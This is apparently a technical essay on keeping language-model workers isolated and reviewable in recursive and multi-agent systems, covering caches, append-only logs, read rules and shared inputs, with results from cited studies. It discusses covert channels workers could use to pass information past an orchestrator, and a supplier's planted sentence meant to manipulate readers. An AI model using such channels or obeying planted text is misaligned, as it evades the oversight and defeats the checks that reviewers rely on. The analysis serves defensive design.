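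A summarized context is weaker because anything the summary leaves out is lost, so the computation never has more than about *S* symbols of memory, however good the summaries are. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context does better. A deep stack can keep far more than *S* symbols in its paused contexts, each of which waits for one answer and then continues. The stack's advantage depends on EXP being larger than PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

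Theorem 4 shows that a more elaborate orchestrator would not raise this limit. It covers systems that parse outputs, use tools and combine several models, as long as each call stores at most *L* symbols. An ordinary program with access to the same tools could solve, in at most 2<sup>O(*L*)</sup> steps, any problem that such a system solves. Working agent systems already use call and return. Extra machinery may well make them faster or more accurate, but it cannot make them solve a larger class of problems within the same local space.

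These theorems prove that suitable model weights exist, but not that training will find them. The depth of the stack may also have to grow exponentially. Recursion also does not shorten the material a worker must read. To find one clause in a long contract, some worker still has to read the contract or have a way to retrieve the clause.

### State that travels inside questions

Hubinger's chain has no notes file, and each worker does one small step. But every question contains the whole machine, so the machine is passed from worker to worker. The chain works like Ought's series of fifteen-minute workers. If language-model workers can write questions of any length, they can rebuild a long-running agent without any shared memory.

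In the contract dispute, the reader of the firms' e-mails could return a page of suspicions. The head of branch C could paste that page into the next reader's question, and that reader could add to it and return it. Nobody edits an old entry, and the orchestrator knows who wrote every message. A reviewer can check that each reader responded sensibly to the page it received, but can't tell from that exchange whether the page deserved any trust.

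A limit on the depth of calls does not prevent this. An earlier method from the same group shows why. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, keep everything in one context but delete working that the model has finished with. Markers divide the text into earlier context *C*, working *T* and answer *A*. When the model writes the closing marker, the software makes the replacement

*C T A* → *C A*

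The answer may itself be a new question that contains the updated state. The software then deletes the old working, and the model starts on the new question. Yang and colleagues call this tail recursion, after the programming technique. The process can repeat any number of times while the context stays about the same size. They prove that a fixed model can simulate a machine that takes *t* steps and uses *s* cells by writing O(*t*) tokens with a context of length O(*s*).

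The designer therefore has to limit the size of both questions and answers. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16,600 bits, which is plenty of room for a plan, while a day of the year needs fewer than nine bits. The designer must also limit how long each worker runs, because a worker that asks many short questions can build up a long record in its own context.

Limiting workers to short messages reduces the range of problems they can solve by less than one might expect. Hubinger's tree solves a larger class of problems than his chain, and its questions contain only the problem and two numbers. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the two numbers together take about 200 bits. A worker could misuse those bits to carry other information, but the orchestrator can check them. For example, a worker asked about step *i* should ask only about step *i* − 1.

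### Do recursive models work better in practice?

Yang and colleagues tested call and return on two kinds of search. The first was SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, on examples of a standard search method that picks a variable, tries "true", and goes back to try "false" if that leads to a contradiction. Each attempt was a call, and every call also received the original problem.

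| Model | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, fine-tuned | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The recursive model was trained on easy and medium puzzles of this kind, while the other models were only prompted, and their scores came from an earlier benchmark study. The table therefore can't separate the effect of recursion from that of training. The recursive model wasn't trained on hard puzzles, so its 64% score on them suggests that it learned some of the search procedure. But each level had only 100 test puzzles, so the margin of error is about nine points either way.

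The second experiment was a fairer comparison. The task was to decide whether the player to move could force a win from a given position in Go on a 4×4 board. Yang and colleagues trained three small models from scratch, each with 3.18 million parameters, on the same examples from an exact solver and for the same number of updates. One wrote its whole search in a single context (chain of thought), one used PENCIL's deletion rule, and one used call and return.

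| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the solver's search | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right verdict with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context used (tokens) | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The methods were almost equal when scored only on the final verdict, with scores between 96.5% and 99.2%. On a small board, a model can get a yes-or-no question right through a lucky guess or a shortcut. The methods differed when the researchers replayed each written search and checked every move. This difference matters for oversight because a reviewer needs steps that support the answer. On longer searches, however, even the recursive model failed to reproduce the solver's search more than 60% of the time.

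PENCIL's tests show how much deletion can help even without isolating subtasks. On SAT puzzles with ten variables, Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy with deletion and 50% with ordinary chain of thought, which is no better than guessing. On QBF, a harder logic problem, also with ten variables, deletion cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. A PENCIL model with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of the five-house version of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. PENCIL still sees the surrounding context while it works on a subtask, and the Go results suggest that hiding this context helps further.

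Mistakes can still spread through a recursive model. Returning from a call discards the faulty working, so that working can't mislead a sibling call, but a wrong answer still goes up to the parent. If a result depends on 100 steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, all of them are right only about 37% of the time.

### What a model learns when it can't see the rest

A model that sees the whole history could in theory learn to ignore the irrelevant parts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Some models saw the full record of the calculation at every step, while others saw only the current subtask and the answers returned to it. Both groups performed the same underlying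 calculations.

Isolation made little difference on new expressions of the kind used in training. The isolated models needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the others caught up. The theory predicts this, because a modestly larger model with access to everything can reconstruct the isolated view.

The results changed when the calculations became longer. After training on records of up to 595 tokens, the isolated model scored 99.6% on records 1.5 to 2 times that limit, while the model with the full record scored 14.2%. On records more than five times the training limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. Part of the isolated model's drop came from subtasks that were longer than any in training.

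To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers planted shortcuts. In one test, a subtask deep in the calculation produced a digit *z*. The software raised *z* to the fourth power, kept the last digit and added a number *y*. During training, the researchers chose *y* so that the final answer always equalled *z*. If *z* is 3, for example, the fourth power is 81, which ends in 1, so *y* is 2 and the answer is 3. A model that sees the full record can copy the 3, but the isolated model sees only the 1 and the 2 and has to add them.

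The researchers then changed *y*. If *y* becomes 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies still writes 3. The model with the full record was right in 7.0% of cases and wrote *z* in 92.7%, while the isolated model was right in 87.3%. Across six such tests, the isolated models scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, and the models with the full record scored at most 14.7%.

This protection covers only information that the returned answer leaves out. Four digits have fourth powers that end in 1, so returning 1 doesn't reveal *z*. When Yang and colleagues tried a version in which each returned value corresponded to exactly one *z*, the isolated model could learn the shortcut too. They left such versions out of the six tests. Isolation fails in the same way when an answer encodes a worker's hidden notes.

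These were small models that learned arithmetic from scratch, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large model that receives subtasks through a prompt. The direction of the effect is consistent with the 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which separate contexts reduced the effect of a misleading suggestion. Together, the two results suggest that isolation can make workers more reliable in unfamiliar cases, as well as easier to review.

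### The price of recomputation

The Fibonacci numbers start with 0 and 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a worker that receives the question "What is *F*(*n*)?" asks two others for *F*(*n* − 1) and *F*(*n* − 2) and adds their answers. Workers that receive *F*(0) or *F*(1) answer at once. If *C*(*n*) is the number of calls needed, including the first, then

*C*(*n*) = 1 + *C*(*n* − 1) + *C*(*n* − 2), with *C*(0) = *C*(1) = 1

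The solution is *C*(*n*) = 2*F*(*n* + 1) − 1. For *n* = 30, that is 2,692,537 calls for only 31 different questions, from *F*(0) to *F*(30). Workers answer the question about *F*(1) 832,040 times.

To avoid the waste, the orchestrator can store each answer and reuse it, or the workers can pass on what they have found so far. In the second case, each question contains the number of steps left and the two latest values: (30; 0, 1), then (29; 1, 1), then (28; 1, 2), and so on.

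| Method | Workers started | What each question contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without storage | 2,692,537 | *n* |
| Tree with stored answers | 31 | *n* |
| Chain | 31 | The steps left and two running values |

The chain is as efficient as storage but harder to review. A reviewer who sees the question (20; 56, 89) can't tell that 56 should be 55 without going back through the ten earlier steps. If a worker is asked for *F*(10) and answers 56, the reviewer can work out the right value from the question alone.

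Hubinger's tree has the same problem on a larger scale. Most of its questions lead to two or three more about the previous step, so a run of only 100 steps needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ calls. But there are at most 101², or 10,201, different questions about those steps. Yang and colleagues note the same problem in their own construction and say that storing answers can reduce it, though their basic model does not store them. Even with storage, a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ stored answers.

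### An answer cache that changes nothing

An *answer cache* is a write-once store of answers, each looked up by the exact question and inputs that produced it. Before starting a worker, the orchestrator checks the store for an answer to the same question and inputs. If it finds one, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts the worker and stores the result.

This is shared memory, since one worker's output reaches another through a store. But it changes no answer if three conditions hold:

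- A worker sees only its question, its inputs and the answers to its own subquestions.
- Workers are deterministic, so the same context always produces the same output.
- The splitting of questions always comes to an end.

To see why, let *A*(*q*) be the answer to *q* without a cache. The store is still empty when the first worker finishes, so that worker returns *A*(*q*) for its question *q*. Now suppose that every answer so far has been *A*(*q*) for its question *q*. The next worker to finish has received only such answers, whether fresh or stored. Its context is therefore the same, token for token, as it would have been without a cache, and so is its answer. By induction, every worker returns the same answer as it would without a cache.

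By the same argument, the cache preserves non-interference between siblings. A worker in branch A can cause an answer to be stored before branch B asks for it, but can't affect its content, so branch B receives the same text either way. Only the timing differs, because a stored answer arrives sooner. This difference creates a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, which the orchestrator can close by preventing workers from measuring the delay.

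The lookup has to include everything the worker sees, including the original problem if the orchestrator places it at the head of every call. The match must also be exact, so "When was delivery due?" and "What was the deadline?" are separate entries, even though a person would give the same answer to both. A cache that matched similar questions would save more work, but it could give a worker the answer to a different question, and the proof would fail. An exact cache saves work only when workers repeat a question word for word, so a designer who wants savings has to prescribe the form of the questions.

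### When workers answer at random

Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Even if a model always takes the most probable token, its answers may vary on a busy server unless the server uses routines like those LMSYS described.

Randomness breaks the proof in two ways. Suppose branches A and B both ask whether the contract's dates put the day first. Without a cache, each gets its own random answer. With a cache, B gets A's answer if A asked first, and its own if A never asked. B's answer then depends on what A did, so the cache causes unintended interference between sibling branches.

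The cache also makes the branches share errors. Suppose a worker gets this question wrong 10% of the time. If three workers answer it independently, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, and a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the orchestrator instead stores the first answer and gives it to all three branches, all three are wrong 10% of the time. Each branch is as accurate as before, but their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right.

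The orchestrator can remove the interference by calculating the starting value for the random choices (the *seed*) from the question and inputs, so that the same question with the same inputs always gets the same draw. If the server is otherwise deterministic, the workers meet the conditions of the proof again. The shared error remains, because every branch still relies on one draw. To get independent answers, the orchestrator has to number the samples and include the number in both the seed and the lookup. Three samples then require three workers, so the designer has to decide which questions are important enough to answer more than once.

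## Does an append-only log keep workers isolated?

The question and its inputs determine what an answer cache holds, so workers can't choose its content and the cache doesn't change any answers. In an append-only log, workers can write whatever they like, but they can't change or remove existing entries. This restriction protects the record of what happened, but it doesn't stop one worker from influencing another. How isolated the workers remain depends on who may read the log and when.

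### From entries to current state

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. Each of its log entries has an identifier, a type, some content, the name of whoever produced it, a pointer to the entry that caused it, and a time. Leaving out the times, a log of this kind for the contract dispute might begin as follows:

| Entry | Type | Writer | Caused by | Content |
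|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Orchestrator | – | When was delivery due, and when did the goods arrive? |
| 2 | Value | Reader of document 2 (delivery schedule) | 1 | Deadline = 15 February |
| 3 | Value | Reader of document 3 (annex of definitions) | 1 | Date order = day first |
| 4 | Value | Reader of document 8 (carrier's invoice) | 1 | Deadline = 15 March |

The workers send their messages to a single program instead of writing to the log themselves. The program adds the worker's name and the time, gives each message the next number, and appends it. This settles the order when two workers finish at the same moment. It also makes attribution reliable, because no worker can fill in the name field.

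To find the current state, a program replays the entries. It starts from an empty state *S*<sub>0</sub> and applies each entry *e*<sub>k</sub> in turn:

*S*<sub>k</sub> = *apply*(*S*<sub>k−1</sub>, *e*<sub>k</sub>)

Programmers call this event sourcing. The same entries always produce the same state, so a reviewer can reconstruct what the log held at any moment. Replaying the log works even though a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, because the program reuses the responses recorded in the log instead of calling the model again.

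Suppose *apply* lets a new value replace an older one. After entry 3 the deadline is 15 February, and after entry 4 it is 15 March. The worker that misread the carrier's invoice did not change entry 2, so the log passes the integrity test, but everyone who asks for the current deadline now gets the wrong date. Preventing this requires another rule inside *apply*, such as letting only the worker that reads the delivery schedule set the deadline, and a log can be append-only without such a rule.

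### How a log becomes ordinary memory

Imagine that the workers want a store of named variables that all of them can read and overwrite. If they can all read the log, they already have one:

- To write the value *v* to the variable *x*, a worker appends "*x* = *v*".
- To read *x*, it searches back from the end for the latest entry that names *x* and takes the value there.
- To erase *x*, it appends "*x* = empty".

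The proof is by induction on the number of operations. At the start, both the log and the ordinary store are empty. Suppose that after *k* operations the latest entry for each variable matches the value in the ordinary store. If the next operation writes to *x*, the new entry becomes the latest one for *x* and holds the new value, and the latest entries for other variables do not change. If the next operation is a read, it returns the matching value and changes nothing. Every read therefore returns what the ordinary store would have returned.

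If every worker can read an append-only log, workers can use it to carry out any plan they could carry out through a rewritable notes file. The only difference is that they can't erase the evidence. One worker can still leave an unfinished plan for another to extend. Workers can also settle on a common plan by each appending a proposal and all adopting the one with the lowest number.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon that already erases text from the model's view in this way. The software keeps an append-only record of everything each agent does. When someone rewinds an agent to an earlier turn, the software appends an entry that hides the later turns from the model but leaves them in the record.

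Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, makes a more favourable case for logs, based on the CALM theorem in distributed computing. Under this theorem, a program can run on many machines without coordination and still reach consistent results if and only if it never has to withdraw a conclusion when more information arrives. For example, "Some reader has reported a deadline of 15 February" stays true whatever entries are added later, whereas "The deadline is 15 February" can be replaced by a later entry. The theorem therefore covers collecting entries but not reading the latest value, which is the step that lets a log serve as memory. It also guarantees only consistency, so workers can hold consistent copies of a log and still all be misled by what it contains.

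A log open to every worker therefore isolates workers no better than the labelled notebook that nobody can edit. The log preserves integrity and attribution but fails the test of non-interference.

### Four reading rules

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the foundations for the Bell–LaPadula model, which in its developed form classifies access by whether it lets a user observe an object and whether it lets the user alter it. Read access allows only observing, *append* access allows only altering, and write access allows both. A worker with only append access can add entries to the log but can't see what is there. Most append-only logs also give workers read access, and the two together let information flow in both directions, just as write access does.

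Designers can choose among at least four rules about reading.

**Everyone reads everything.** In the case just described, a worker may read the log several times and find more entries each time, so a reviewer has to know both what the log contains and when the worker read it.

**Each worker reads a snapshot.** The orchestrator gives a worker the log only up to a certain entry. If all siblings get the same cut-off, fixed when their parent splits the question, none of them can see what another writes. If the orchestrator instead takes a fresh snapshot whenever a worker starts, a slow starter sees the entries of its faster siblings. A fresh snapshot can also include entries from cousins. The readers in branch A may have finished by the time the head of branch B assigns its four documents, so branch B's readers should inherit the cut-off that their head received.

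**Only the orchestrator reads.** Workers can only append to the log, and the orchestrator copies what each worker needs into that worker's input. Siblings stay separate if the orchestrator copies text only between parents and children. It could also copy entry 3, the rule about dates, from branch A to the worker with the receipt. Branch A would then influence branch B, but through one line that a reviewer can find in the worker's recorded input.

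If only a final worker reads the log, after all the others have finished, the others cannot influence one another through it, even indirectly. The final worker gets everything in the log at once, including the sentence that the supplier planted in its covering letter.

| Who reads | Local reviewability | Non-interference between siblings | Bounded communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Weak: the reviewer must read the log as it stood at each look | No | No |
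| Each worker, from a snapshot | Good while the snapshot is short | Yes, if siblings share a cut-off | Zero between those siblings, no limit from earlier workers |
| Only the orchestrator | Good | Yes, unless it copies text from one sibling to another | Limited to what it copies |
| Nobody until the end | Good, except for the final worker | Yes | Zero between earlier workers, no limit to the final one |

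Integrity and attribution hold under all four rules. Carry-over between tasks depends instead on whether the orchestrator starts each task with a new log.

Convenience features can leak information to a worker that is only allowed to append. For example, if the program that writes the log tells a worker the number of its new entry, the worker learns how many entries others have added. Similarly, agents in L3M send letters by appending to each other's inboxes, which they can't read. But when the recipient reads a letter, the software adds a mark that the sender can watch for, so the recipient could signal back by choosing when to read. By default, L3M closes this route between siblings by not letting them write to each other.

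### Isolated workers read old information

A worker with a snapshot may rely on something that has since changed. Engineers who build shared memory usually treat this as a fault. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, gives the example of several agents fixing one software bug. Two read a shared description that names PostgreSQL as the database. A third then changes the description to SQLite. The first two finish their work for the wrong database, and no error appears.

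S-Bus is a program that sits between the agents and their shared memory. It records which version of each text an agent has fetched. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus compares those versions with the current ones and refuses the save if any has changed. The agent then has to read again and redo the work. Khan tested this with agents planning data pipelines. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated view of the shared memory, compared with none of 638 with it on. This is expected, because S-Bus refuses such saves.

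The check did not make the work more coherent. When each agent wrote its own text and only read the others', a language model acting as judge rated every result coherent, whether the agents had read fresh or old versions. When all agents wrote to one shared text, the judge flagged contradictions in 100% of results with the check and 85.6% without it. In a separate experiment, S-Bus preserved all 40 contributions in each trial, including any that contradicted each other, while plain overwriting left only 10.

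An append-only log has the same problem. It keeps every contribution, but entries 2 and 4 give different deadlines and someone has to decide between them. The refusals also interfere with workers, because what one agent writes determines whether another must start again. A designer can't both warn a worker about every change its siblings make and keep it unaffected by them. Old information does less harm when workers divide a question about fixed documents than when a team edits live software, because only the workers' own findings change while they work.

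Khan's measurements also suggest that a record of reads misses some of what influences an agent. In one workload, only 26.1% of the references that agents made in a single step reached S-Bus as requests. A model can keep using text it fetched earlier as long as that text remains in its context.

### What three log-based systems have shown

ESAA, ActiveGraph and L3M all make a log the authoritative record of what agents did, but they let agents read very different parts of it.

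*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to letting only the orchestrator read the log. An agent working on software returns a proposal in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks the proposal against that format and the agent's permissions, records it in the log, changes the files, and recomputes a table of tasks. The agent never receives the raw log, only a "purified view" containing the facts the program selects for the agent's current step. To verify a run, the program replays the log and compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the resulting table with the stored hash.

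Dos Santos Filho ran two case studies. The first produced a simple web page in 9 tasks, with 49 log entries. The second was a clinical dashboard with 50 planned tasks, for which four agents built on different models generated 86 log entries in about fifteen hours. According to the abstract, both runs succeeded, but the second had completed only 31 of its 50 tasks. Its log contains 30 completion entries, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, even though the state in this design is supposed to follow from the log.

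The studies show that several agents can work at once while one program puts their results in order. They provide little evidence on whether the controls work. The program rejected no output in either run, so its ability to reject bad output wasn't tested. The studies also had no comparison system, so the claim that the selected view was essential for keeping agents coherent is untested. The hash covers the task table but not the code the agents wrote, and it would miss a change that someone made consistently to both the log and the table.

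ActiveGraph's components are not isolated, because they influence one another through a shared log. No script directs them. Each component monitors a graph that the program computes from the log, and acts when a certain pattern appears. Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies for an investor and produces 671 log entries from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Anyone can trace a statement in the final memo back to the call that produced it. But the demonstration uses recorded model responses, so two identical runs show only that replay works, not how live agents behave. Nakajima makes no claim about accuracy and leaves open how to order entries when several programs write at once.

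ActiveGraph could, however, make isolation much easier to test. It can branch a run at any entry and reuse the recorded responses up to that point, so a change at step 150 of 200 requires running only the remaining steps. It also stores a hash of every complete request to a model. A tester could branch the contract dispute just before branch A's remark about the supplier, change the remark, and run both versions. If the request to the worker with the receipt has the same hash in both, the remark made no difference to that worker's context. Nakajima proposes branching as a way to compare decisions, but testing isolation would use the same records.

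L3M gives each agent a private log. Only the software around the agent writes to the log, and the model sees a view computed from it. Parents can read the logs of all their descendants, and agents otherwise communicate by letter. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. They prove, among other things, that an agent's permission to change stored files never extends to any agent's log. The software fills in the sender of each letter, and they also prove that a letter's text cannot pass for a second letter from someone else. These proofs cover separate checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make the system secure, and they leave covert channels out of scope.

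In their experiments on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts each, agents succeeded on 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the software could undo or had limited in advance, and on 41.7% when they also had a command line. Claude Code, a rival system, reached 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks switched off. The differences reflect the choice of tools and how well each system has been tuned. None of the comparisons changes who can read a log, so they don't show how much private logs reduce success rates.

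### Does a shared notebook improve the answer?

Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, come nearer to measuring what shared notes are worth. Their agents planned trips of three to seven days. Four experts looked up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and another agent wrote the itinerary. All of them could read a common conversation. In one version of the system, the software also copied every expert's search results into a notebook. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

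| Measure | Conversation only | With notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every constraint | 1.25% | 5.00% |
| Plans that met all the traveller's requirements | 5.00% | 13.75% |
| Single requirements met | 12.90% | 39.78% |
| Plans delivered | 97.50% | 96.25% |

Ou and colleagues also report 18% fewer errors from invented details, such as hotels that don't exist. Every percentage for whole plans is a multiple of 1.25, which fits a test of 80 trips. If there were 80, the fourfold improvement in the first row means the notebook raised the number of fully correct plans from one to four. The third row is better evidence because it counts many more items.

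In the paper, experts write to the notebook but can't read it, and only the part of the system that compiles the final plan reads it. This is close to the rule that nobody reads until the end. Meiklejohn instead describes the notebook as a log that agents read before they propose anything new. The notebook helped by giving the last worker exact names and numbers in place of what survived in a long conversation, which didn't require experts to see each other's notes. But the experts did share the conversation, and nobody tested the notebook without it.

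A second comparison suggests that waiting until the end can lower accuracy. In the first experiment, the experts spoke once each, in a fixed order. Ou and colleagues then let a language model decide who should speak next, so that the hotel expert could try again if its first choice exceeded the budget. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of fully correct plans rose from 15% to 25%, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Workers that can't react to each other's findings would miss this gain unless the orchestrator sends them a new question. In the contract dispute, the root could ask the worker with the receipt to look again, this time with the rule about dates in its input.

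### When the log is too long to read

A model can easily read the log that sixteen workers produce, but not one from thousands, and it may lose track of the current state well before the log outgrows its context. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested this with logs in which people grant, withdraw and restore permissions. The model had to decide whether a given service currently had permission to act. The logs came in pairs that differed only in the order of the deciding entries or in one field. The two logs in each pair had opposite correct answers, so guessing scored 50%.

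Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 entries and 48% after 256. The much stronger gpt-oss-120b still scored 95% after 256 entries, only four points below its score when given the current state instead of the log. After 1,024 entries, it scored 87% from the log and 99% from the state, which took about a twentieth as many tokens. In a second run, that gap was nine points instead of twelve. Stronger models can evidently use longer logs, so the newest ones would probably begin to fail only at even greater lengths. No proof sets a limit for a model that sees the whole log in order.

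Once a log is too long, something has to select what each worker reads. Many memory systems select the lines that look most relevant to the question. Guo and Guo prove that this can fail however capable the reader is. Take a log with *m* entries about one permission, which alternately grant and withdraw it, and a second log in which the last two entries have changed places. The filter keeps *b* lines and ignores their order when it chooses. There are (*m* − 1)/2 withdrawals that look alike to it, and as many restorations, so the chance that it keeps either of the last two entries is at most 2*b*/(*m* − 1). If it keeps neither, both logs leave the reader with the same text, and the reader can only guess. Its average error is therefore at least

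½ × (1 − 2*b*/(*m* − 1)) = ½ − *b*/(*m* − 1)

With 101 entries and five lines kept, the error rate is 45%. A filter that keeps the last valid entry for each permission makes no such errors, but it has to apply the rules for which entries replace others, so in effect it computes the current state.

Language models were poor at tracking a log's current state by themselves. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B maintain a summary and rewrite it every 16 entries. After 256 entries, its answers were no better than chance. The model had dropped permissions it treated as inactive, even though it had room to keep them, and only 8 of 80 final summaries mentioned the permission being asked about. Yet the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. When the model interpreted single lines and ordinary code updated the state, 80% of answers were correct after 256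 entries. This favours having models make small judgements and a fixed program combine them, an arrangement that also suits isolation.

The filter is a channel because it determines what every later worker sees. A model that summarizes the log reads the supplier's planted sentence and may repeat its substance as fact, without attribution. Guo and Guo treat memory as a channel whose capacity is its size. A 512-token summary can carry about 8,700 bits, far more than the 110 to 281 bits needed to describe the permissions in their tests. Even a filter that copies entries word for word can convey about 76 bits through its choice of 10 entries out of 900.

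Workers can also exploit a filter with a simple rule. If each worker sees only the latest 50 entries, anyone can hide the deadline from the next worker by appending 50 new ones, even though the original entry stays in the log. Showing the latest value of each variable prevents that, but it brings back the misread invoice, since entry 4 is later than entry 2. In a related result, Guo and Guo prove that filters that consider time but not authority can fail completely when less authoritative entries follow the decisive one.

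A safer filter is a fixed program with a list of which writers may set which values, and it passes on only those values. It would give the worker with the receipt the rule about dates, but withhold the remark that the supplier "looks to be in breach" and the planted sentence. However, someone has to decide beforehand which values to list. If the list has no entry for a changed definition of delivery, the buyer's change request (document 9) stays in the log, correctly attributed and unaltered, but never reaches the worker that needs it.

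## What can still go wrong when workers share only a read-only input?

Workers write every entry in a log, so a worker who reads the log sees what the others wrote. The twelve documents in the contract dispute existed before the first worker started, so if nobody can change them, all sixteen workers can read them without learning anything about one another. The workers can still all make the same mistake, because one false document misleads everyone who reads it.

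### Freezing and serving the input

Before the first worker starts, the orchestrator copies the documents, computes a hash of each copy and saves the hashes where no worker can write. It computes the hash again each time it serves a document. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to produce two different texts with the same hash, so a match shows that the text has not changed since it was copied. The checks can't detect false information that was already in the documents when they were copied, such as a forged warehouse receipt.

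The orchestrator should freeze the text that workers will read. If the receipt is a scan, the software that converts it to text might read the stamp as "02/03" on one run and "02/08" on the next, so the orchestrator has to convert it only once, before hashing.

The orchestrator can then give every worker the whole input, give each worker a slice, or let workers request pages and run searches. In the last two cases, it should record where each passage starts and ends so that a reviewer can retrieve the same passage from the frozen copy.

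### When serving documents opens a channel

Worker A can't affect worker B through any of these arrangements if each response depends only on the frozen documents *D* and the request:

*response* = *serve*(*D*, *request*)

The proof is by induction on B's requests. With B's question and random choices fixed, B's context starts out the same whatever A does, so B's first request is the same. The response depends only on that request and *D*, so it is also the same, and so is B's context when B makes its second request. The same argument applies to every later request.

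Many search engines break the condition because they adjust their rankings based on use. If branch A opens the supplier's covering letter five times, such an engine may move the letter to the top of branch B's results. Branch A has then changed what branch B reads, even though A wrote nothing. A visible count of how often workers have opened each document has a similar effect. So does a shared limit on searches, because B can infer from a refusal that others have used up the allowance.

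A designer can avoid these channels by ranking documents with a fixed formula that uses only the frozen text. BM25, a standard formula, scores a document by how often it contains the search words and gives rare words more weight. The orchestrator also has to save any web pages beforehand, because a worker might change a live page, for instance by posting a comment.

### One bad document reaches every worker

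The 2.8% chance of a wrong majority among three workers that each err 10% of the time assumes that their errors are independent. Now suppose that in 5% of cases the shared input contains something that misleads all three, and that they err independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.0766

or about 7.7%. Adding workers helps less and less, because no number of them can bring the figure below 5%. If each worker instead had its own source, with a separate 5% chance of being misleading, the error would keep falling:

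| Workers | No misleading input | One shared input, misleading in 5% of cases | Separate inputs, each misleading in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. On a yes-or-no question, three independent workers who all agree are wrong about 0.14% of the time, but with the shared input this rises to about 6.9%. A reviewer who treated the workers as independent would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about fifty.

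In the contract dispute, the root could get the arrival date from three readers, one with the warehouse receipt, one with the inspection report and one with the carrier's invoice. This helps only if the documents have separate origins. If the carrier copied its date from the receipt, a wrong date on the receipt would also appear on the invoice, so agreement between those two readers would not independently confirm the date.

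A hostile document is worse than a false one because its author can write it to manipulate the workers. If all sixteen workers can read the whole input, they may all read the sentence planted in the covering letter. If each worker gets only a slice, only the reader of document 4 receives the sentence directly, and limiting what that reader may pass on can contain it further.

### A long input outside the context

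The best-known system that lets a model query a stored input is the recursive language model, or RLM, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built for inputs too long for a context. The figures below come from a version revised in 2026. An RLM works as follows:

1. The software puts the input into a variable in a Python session, where variables keep their values from one command to the next.
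2. The root model sees only the question, the input's length, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it up or sends pieces to other model calls. The software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of anything it prints.
4. This repeats until the model marks a value as its final answer.

At depth 0 the root can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can run code and call other models themselves.

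Zhang and colleagues used four tests. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software projects of up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), and each answer requires facts from several documents. The 50 OOLONG tasks require the model to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token input and combine the results. The 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks require it to compare nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token input. GPT-5 was the root model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini ran the sub-calls. The table gives scores in percent, with the average cost per task in brackets where the paper reports one.

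| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Input in context, with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Input in context, with BM25 search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
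| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
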